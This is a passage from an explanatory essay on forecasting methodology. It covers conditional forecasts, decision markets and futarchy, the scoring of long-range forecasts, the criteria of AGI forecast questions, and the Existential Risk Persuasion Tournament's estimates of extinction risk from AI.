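A few months later, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reported that the result depended on a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that did not fit the pattern. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their wider test of 84 statistical models, of which 81 showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from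 Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the criticism and said that their article had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample. The claim that ideology drove the estimates is therefore too uncertain to rely on. The dispute is also about how to code a variable and weight the data, the kinds of choices that divided the original teams.

An AI system that gives a single estimate of a policy's effect is much like a team that reports one model out of many. Users could ask it to analyse the data in a hundred defensible ways and show the spread of results. A wide spread would be a good reason to distrust the single estimate, but a narrow spread would not show that the estimate was right, because all hundred analyses could share a mistake. In the example of the 80 districts, every analysis that ignored how the police chief chose the districts would make patrols appear to cause robberies.

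### Accurate forecasts that give the wrong effect

Before acting, a government might try to avoid these problems by asking for forecasts. It could ask how many people will die in a pandemic if it requires masks and how many will die if it does not, then subtract one number from the other. These are conditional forecasts, and people can score each one against the actual number of deaths only if its condition is met.

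*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why the subtraction can fail. Masks may reduce deaths, but deaths also make governments more likely to require masks. A forecaster who learns there will be a mandate can infer that the pandemic is probably severe, and so may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that mandates save lives. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that economists have long had this problem with data about the past, and that here it affects forecasts.

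A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Severe and mild waves of infection are equally likely. The government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones, and every mandate cuts deaths by 20%.

| Wave | Chance of a mandate | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Mild | 20% | 100,000 | 80,000 |

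When there is a mandate, the wave has an 80% chance of being severe, so expected deaths are 0.8 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 80,000 = 336,000. When there is no mandate, the chance is 20%, and expected deaths are 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000. Both forecasts are correct, and no forecaster with the same information could beat them on average over many such waves. Requiring masks in every wave would reduce average deaths by 60,000, from 300,000 to 240,000, yet subtracting the second forecast from the first makes a mandate appear to cause 156,000 deaths.

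The error has the same form as the one about the patrols. The waves with mandates would have killed 420,000 people on average without them, so the mandates saved an average of 84,000 lives per wave. But even without mandates, those waves would have killed an average of 240,000 more people than the waves that had none. The apparent effect of mandates is the sum of the two, −84,000 + 240,000 = 156,000 additional deaths per wave.

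Karger and colleagues proposed instead asking forecasters to estimate deaths on the assumption that the government imposes the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged for the moment. Forecasters can then concentrate on what masks do, without having to consider what would lead a government to act. The mandate's immediacy matters because forecasters in March 2020 who considered a mandate starting in March 2021 would have had to imagine every state the pandemic might have reached by then.

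The baseline must be specified just as carefully. Karger and colleagues compare the immediate mandate with an ordinary forecast, which they note includes some chance that the government will act later anyway. In the invented case, the ordinary forecast is 258,000 deaths, halfway between 336,000 and 180,000. An immediate mandate would appear to save only 18,000 lives, because half of all waves would have had one regardless. The comparison would show the full 60,000 only if forecasters were told to assume no mandate at all.

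The same wording is useful in questions to an AI system. "How many people will die if the government requires masks?" leaves it unclear whether the model should treat the requirement as evidence of how bad the pandemic is. The user can remove the ambiguity by asking how many people would die in the same wave with and without the mandate.

However, the better question is harder to score. The government will either require masks now or not, so at least one of the two forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. The other is also hard to judge, because a government that acts immediately may be responding to alarming figures. Karger and colleagues tried to address this problem by scoring forecasters against one another, including in a tournament on Covid-19 policies.

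### Decision markets

Other proposals still rely on the outcome and use money to make forecasters careful. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If a contract sells for 70 cents, traders are treating the event as about 70% likely. In a conditional market, everyone gets their money back if a stated condition is not met. A decision market uses conditional prices to choose between options. For example, a city could open one market on whether unemployment will fall if it adopts programme A and another for programme B, then adopt the programme whose contract has the higher price.

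The economist Robin Hanson wanted to run whole governments this way and called the system futarchy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, he suggested that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and that a policy become law when market traders expect higher welfare with it than without it.

The city can score forecasts only about the programme it adopts. A single adviser, human or AI, who gets a Brier score for that forecast might believe that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance. If the adviser reported both numbers honestly, the city would adopt A, and the adviser's average score would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But if the adviser claimed that A had only a 5% chance, the city would adopt B, and the honest 10% forecast for B would earn an average score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is much better because lower Brier scores are better. Nobody would ever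 test the lie about A. The Brier score is proper only if the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, and here the adviser's forecast affects which programme the city adopts.

Competition between traders does not remove the problem. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied markets that pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast, where the decision-maker picks the option that looks best. They proved that a trader can profit by exaggerating the prospects of an inferior option. Suppose the market puts A's chance of success at 70%, which is correct, and B's at 30%, when it is really 60%. A trader who corrects B to 60% earns nothing, because the city still adopts A and cancels every trade on B. If the trader raises B to 71% instead, the city adopts B. Since 71% is closer to the truth than 30%, the trader can expect a profit, but the city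 gets the worse programme. The next trader can't earn anything by putting B back to 60%, because the city would return to A and cancel that trade too.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The decision-maker must choose at random, with every option having some chance of adoption, and then divide each score by the probability of the option that was drawn. A city might give its favourite programme a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance. If the unlikely programme is drawn, scores on it are multiplied by 20. This offsets the low chance of drawing it, so every forecast counts equally on average and forecasters cannot gain by steering the choice. The dishonest adviser would then expect a penalty of about 0.63 for lying about A, compared with 0.33 for forecasting honestly.

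This means the city must sometimes adopt a programme that it believes is worse. With a 60% programme and a 10% one, a 5% lottery lowers the average chance of success to 57.5%. That may be acceptable in return for honest advice about job schemes. In the pandemic example, a 5% chance of withholding the mandate would lead to 3,000 more deaths on average. A government could reduce the chance to 0.1%, but it would then have to multiply some of the scores by 1,000. Chen and colleagues showed that the organiser's maximum loss rises as the chance of an unpopular option falls. The government would also have to obey the draw when the unpopular option came up, because traders would lose their incentive to be honest if they expected it to draw again.

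Random choice can also remove the confusion over the mask mandate. If contracts paid out only when a lottery had determined whether to impose one, the mandate would not be evidence of how severe the wave was. The two prices would then reflect expected deaths of 240,000 and 300,000, and the difference between them would be the mandate's expected effect.

In 2025, the blogger Dynomight set off a public argument about whether futarchy can work without such lotteries by publishing *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight argued that prices in conditional markets reflect what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision would cause, and that basing the decision on those prices does not solve this. For example, suppose programme A has a 60% chance of success, while B's chance is either 80% or 30%, with equal probability. On present knowledge B's chance is 55%, so A is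 better. But suppose traders expect an inspection to show which figure is right before the city decides. They then know that the city will adopt B only if its chance is 80%. A contract that pays $1 if B succeeds, and is refunded if B is not adopted, is therefore worth 80 cents today. That price is correct as a conditional forecast, but it is 25 points too high as an estimate of B's chance of success if the city adopted it now.

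Hanson replied that the flaw was minor. In Hanson's view, the bias arises when decision-makers know something that traders did not know when they set the price, and organisers can limit it by letting insiders trade, deciding promptly on the latest prices, or occasionally rejecting a proposal at random. In the example, the early price would do no harm if the city waited for the inspection and used the price set afterwards.

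Hanson's conditions seem realistic for a company whose board can commit to following the price at noon on Friday. They are much harder for a national government to meet, because ministers receive secret briefings, react to emergencies and change their minds under pressure, and traders will try to guess what their decisions reveal. The random rejections would help most in those cases, but a government is least likely to accept them when the policy is a mask mandate or a war.

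## Forecasts whose outcomes arrive too late

A decision market can at least score forecasts about the option a city adopts. But if the city is choosing the height of a sea wall that has to last until 2080, the forecasts won't be scored for more than fifty years, long after the city has to build the wall.

Forecasters could still learn from late results, but they get few chances to do so. Someone who makes 20-year forecasts one at a time gets two results in a 40-year career, compared with about 14,600 for someone who forecasts the next day's rain every day.

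Forecasters can make a hundred 20-year forecasts at once, but outcomes in the same period share causes. A world war would affect trade, migration, public debt and birth rates together, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it could be wrong about all of them. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they reveal as much about a forecaster's average score as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

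independent questions would. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.8. Adding more questions barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here. Telling a 60% forecaster from a 70% one, in the earlier example, took nearly 400.

People will have stopped using an AI model long before the outcome of its long-range forecast is known. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one capability index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that pace, about 150 models would lead in turn before a 20-year forecast resolved. Models remain in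 use for some time after losing the lead, but a score that arrives in 2046 will still describe a model that people no longer use.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Researchers could avoid the wait by grading forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

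Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet would make it come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can compare a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with the measurements.

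Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade if nobody has collected the right data. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. Researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to grade such forecasts found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

The old exercises also rarely included probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for a forecaster who was 90% sure of each, but a good one for a forecaster who was 50% sure. Most of the exercises had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so nobody can tell whether the successful forecasts were difficult. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known studies had apparently never checked the forecasts, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard.

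Most of the faults were present when the forecasts were made, and a careful organiser could have prevented them by asking for probabilities on precisely worded questions. These findings therefore do not show that long-range forecasting is impossible.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did ask for such probabilities, as a small addition to a larger project on expert political judgement. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

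Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance, and they excluded implausible candidates such as Iceland. They counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject, and compared them with other highly educated forecasters.

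The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. It also includes two simple rules. One gives every possible change a probability of zero. The other gives every possible change a probability equal to the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Forecaster or rule | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
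| | Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Always zero | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Always zero | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| | Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to build a bomb follows better-understood principles than the politics of borders.

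Scores worsened with time on both subjects, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in 5, which makes the questions harder. Comparing the forecasters with the actual-frequency rule allows for this. The nuclear experts' score was still about half the rule's after 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' scores were about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

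The experts' success rests on very few events. The nuclear questions involved only three changes, by India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Pakistan tested its weapons just after India did. The main statistical test treated 126 combinations of question and horizon as separate observations, even though a 25-year forecast includes the period covered by a 10-year one. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, that the questions were favourable, and that forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The study is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can contain real information, but it doesn't show how many do.

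### When the question changes before the answer arrives

Even these carefully worded questions led to disputes about what had happened. The researchers first recorded the border between China and India as unchanged, then recalculated the scores with it counted as changed. This one decision, out of 40, worsened the average 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17 for both experts and non-experts.

Forecasts about technology have a harder problem, because the things they describe may not exist when someone writes the question. An example is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The forecasting platform Metaculus tried to make this precise by asking when a single system would pass a set of tests. For "weakly general" AI, the system must:

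- pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in a contest for programs that imitate people;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

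These tests seemed like reasonable signs of general ability when Metaculus chose them, but they now work poorly. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and the platform's administrators have had to explain what winning its silver prize would have required. Developers also have little reason to limit a model to ten practice exams.

People who forecast the answer therefore have to predict whether anyone will run these particular tests, as well as how fast AI will improve. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market, recorded that the median Metaculus forecast had once been 18 October 2025. One trader bet against that year because of the video game and the requirement for a single system. When a forecast date passes without a result, the missed date alone does not show whether progress was slower than forecasters expected or the exact conditions were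 difficult to meet.

The alternative is to let people decide when the time comes. Metaculus's question on the "first general AI system" has stricter tests, but its rules, as copied on Manifold, also allow a credible statement from the developer or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The Manifold market on weakly general AI went further and made the outcome depend on whether "industry experts" agreed that someone had achieved it. One commenter who was interested in betting refused those terms because they thought such experts were biased. The outcome of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depended on whether the market's author would find the system that satisfies Metaculus's rules general enough to feel comfortable calling it AGI.

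A panel can take account of developments that the question's writer did not foresee, but its members may also change what they mean by "general AI". Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a general AI system will exist by 2050, and a 60% chance that the panel would agree it exists if it did. Another forecaster puts these chances at 60% and 90%. Both will forecast 54% and get the same score, although they disagree considerably about the technology.

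The person writing a question can reduce the problem by naming a data source, a replacement in case that source disappears, and the people who will settle disputes. Asking for both a test-based and a panel-based forecast also helps, because a widening gap between them would suggest that the tests no longer measure what people care about.

### Short-term indicators

Forecasters who cannot wait for the final outcome can look for earlier events that point towards it. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, describes small clashes in the South China Sea as possible early warnings of a much larger war. Forecasting tournaments can score predictions of such clashes within months.

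An indicator is informative only if rival views of the distant future predict different values for it. Suppose two views of the sea level in 2080 are equally plausible, and a rapid rise by 2035 has an 80% chance under one and a 40% chance under the other. Seeing the rapid rise would increase the probability of the first view from 50% to 67%. But if the views differ only about whether an ice sheet will collapse after 2050, measurements in 2035 cannot help anyone choose between them.

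The connection between an early indicator and the eventual outcome also has to last. Progress towards a nuclear bomb is a fairly good indicator of a nuclear test because a country must obtain the material before it can test one. A border clash is a weaker indicator of war because governments can respond by negotiating.

An indicator can replace the final outcome in judging whether a policy works only if it also captures all of the policy's important effects on that outcome, including the harmful ones. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with placebos in 1,498 patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had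 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking placebos, so the indicator had failed to capture an effect that more than doubled the death rate.

Early scores can also mislead people about which forecaster to trust. In Tetlock's study, always predicting that no country would become a nuclear power scored as well as the experts after five years and better than the non-experts. After 25 years, it had the worst score of all, at 0.12 against the experts' 0.05, where lower is better.

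A good early record also doesn't help much when forecasters agree about the distant future. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' average forecasts for the next hundred years were almost the same, 40% and 42%, and that question stays open until 2097.

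### Questions that waiting cannot answer

People will be able to check forecasts on the nuclear question for 2097 and the sea level in 2080, provided that someone keeps the forecasts and the rules for grading them. Such forecasts are worth recording now, even though the results may benefit the forecasters' successors rather than the forecasters.

In 2080, engineers will be able to measure how high the sea has risen and how often it came over the city's wall, but they will still have to estimate how much flooding the wall prevented. Residents may still disagree about whether preventing it was worth the cost. An AI system that answers "the wall will prove worthwhile by 2080" makes all of this sound like a single forecast that can be checked in that year. Users can ask it to separate what can be measured by then from what will remain an estimate or a value judgement.

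The probability of an event can also remain unknown after its deadline has passed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. If it was 5% in each of those 25 years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout was still about 28%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the smaller figure but does not rule out the larger one, and nobody can rerun those years for more evidence.

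## Probabilities of unique events and human extinction

Forecasts of any unique event are hard to check for the same reason as forecasts of a nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, which did not happen. A single outcome cannot refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but it is evidence for whichever forecast gave it the higher probability. In 2022, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among a group of AI experts and 0.38% among a group of people with excellent forecasting records. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to compare them. Survival has a 97% probability under the higher forecast and 99.62% under the lower one, so if humanity is alive in 2100, someone who initially found the two equally credible should have 50.7% confidence in the lower one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*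 points out that survival would hardly show who was right.

Some theorists have concluded that such numbers are meaningless. The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the long-run frequency of a result in a series of similar trials, and denied that a single person could have a probability of dying. Others, following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treat a probability as a degree of belief that someone is prepared to act on, for example by betting at the corresponding odds. On their view, a unique event can have a probability, but two people with the same evidence may assign it different ones. People who forecast extinction nearly always mean a degree of belief, which leaves open what could justify one number over another.

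### Reference classes

People usually justify a probability for a new case by citing a frequency from a set of past cases, called a reference class. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, for example, an insurer looks at the records of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that such estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for selling insurance.

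But every case belongs to many classes, and nothing in the case determines which one to use. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, observed that a forecaster could still treat the event as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class would give a different frequency.

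For human extinction, the choice of reference class matters even more. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. But every other human species, including the Neanderthals, has died out, a much worse record. For AI, forecasters have also tried the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI system far more capable than people, or lose control of it, and that those are the main uncertainties.

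### Evidence from having survived

Humanity's survival so far looks like useful evidence about natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending the species each century, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 97%.

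Only survivors can examine the record of past catastrophes. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from being here to count them. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 inhabited planets and leaves survivors on 50 of the 500 it strikes. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their history.

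The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion that this biases estimates made from the historical record. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no past catastrophe want to know whether they live in the dangerous universe just described or in a harmless one where the catastrophe never happens. In the harmless universe, all 1,000 planets have survivors and no past catastrophe, compared with 500 in the dangerous one, so the evidence favours the harmless universe by two to one. But if the inhabitants take their own existence for granted and compare only planets with survivors, the share with no past catastrophe is 100% in the harmless universe and 91% in the dangerous one, so the evidence barely favours the harmless universe.

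Critics of the anthropic shadow say that being alive is evidence. Philosophers often use the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Philosophers have not settled how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute makes little difference for AI, because 3,000 centuries without advanced AI are little evidence about its dangers on either view.

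### Asteroids and AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to governments relying on estimates of extinction risk, but not to people publishing them. They argue that a government must give people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of skill. They think all three are missing for extinction caused by AI.

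Their exception is asteroid impact, where frequencies can be combined with theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose they record 100 small impacts a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts six times rarer. Impacts with ten billion times the energy would then happen about once in 600,000 years. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture.

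This extends a curve beyond most of the data, as the radiation scientists did with their mice. But the physics of impacts is well understood, and the craters on the Moon provide a record that does not depend on anyone on Earth having survived.

For very small risks, the chance that even a good model is wrong can matter more than the model's result. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the model's figure. Someone has to estimate that 1% by judgment, because no model can supply it.

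Forecasters have tried to build a theory for AI by assuming, for example, that a system with general human abilities would need about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than the physics of asteroids, and point out that these assumptions don't address whether people would lose control of the system.

A reader commenting on their essay described another difference between asteroids and AI. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids if people did nothing, then estimate how much a defence would help. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so there is no obvious baseline without safety work. A forecast of 3% therefore combines a view of how dangerous AI is with a guess about how hard people will try to make it safe.

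### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

The remaining justification is a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people cannot tell from records who exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

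The numbers are so large because G's flaw rarely matters. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even then the error changes G's score very little. One forecaster may also have been given easier or luckier questions.

Much of that luck disappears if both forecast the same events, because their scores are then identical on the 99% of events where they agree. The table gives the calculation for a floor of ε, here 0.01. F's advantage has to be 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of events needed is 1.645² times the variance of the difference in scores, divided by the square of the average advantage.

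| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per event | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε³/3 = 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the difference, different events | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Events needed, different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Variance of the difference, same events | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Events needed, same events | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

(The results for different events are higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's because theirs leave out constant factors.)

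Using the same events reduces the number needed to about 110,000. Most of these are still wasted, because only about 1,100 have a true probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of such events could be about a hundred times shorter.

The dispute about extinction is also much wider than the one between F and G. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. That result has only a 5% chance under the first forecaster's probabilities (0.99³⁰⁰) but is almost certain under the second's. The evidence favours the second by about 20 to one, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

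There is no large set of independent, comparable events against which to check a forecast that AI will destroy humanity. A forecaster could be tested on other improbable events, such as the collapse of a particular currency within a month, but the result would matter only if skill at forecasting those events carried over to forecasting extinction. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and the record is no reason to believe the claim.

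They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. But a proper scoring rule rewards the average of the range, not the top. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and gives a 10% chance that it is one in ten should report about 1%. That is 10,000 times the value they think most likely, but it is correct given their doubts.

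### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to estimate these probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist. The tournament included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions.

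Matt Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and finally showed everyone the forecasts and arguments of other groups. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030 and for persuasive explanations. For questions about later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

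A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table shows the median probabilities by 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its discussion, and a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
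|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The groups were further apart on the near future. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.0001% that AI would cause extinction by 2030, and AI experts gave 0.02%, which is 200 times higher. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. A quarter of the superforecasters were above 1%, and another quarter were so close to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell their estimates from zero on the institute's graph.

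Astral Codex Ten suggests that superforecasters and experts agreed where there was plenty of past data and diverged on things that had never happened. The numbers partly support this. For a natural pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, the medians in Clancy's report are 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for experts, a ratio of about two, compared with eight for extinction caused by AI. But the ratio is also under three for an equally deadly engineered pandemic, which has no precedent (4% and 10.25%).

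People's estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it showed graduates examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and asked them to complete "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter.

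### Months of argument and few changed minds

The organisers expected the groups to learn from each other, but after four months neither had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

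Participants offered more ordinary explanations for the failure to agree. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the subject. These accounts come from a few people, but they suggest that the format may be partly responsible.

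Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the best fifth and 3% for the whole group.

This would be a reason to prefer the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting other people's answers were also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. The best fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Hadshar and the institute say that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have already known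 what their colleagues would say.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule of extending the trend.

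Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three language-model benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters.

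The AI results don't settle whether the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk is right, because a person can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not. The institute also found that correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

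Policymakers may still have to choose between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters'. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In Clancy's model, whether governments should speed up science can depend on which group they believe.

### Why give a number at all

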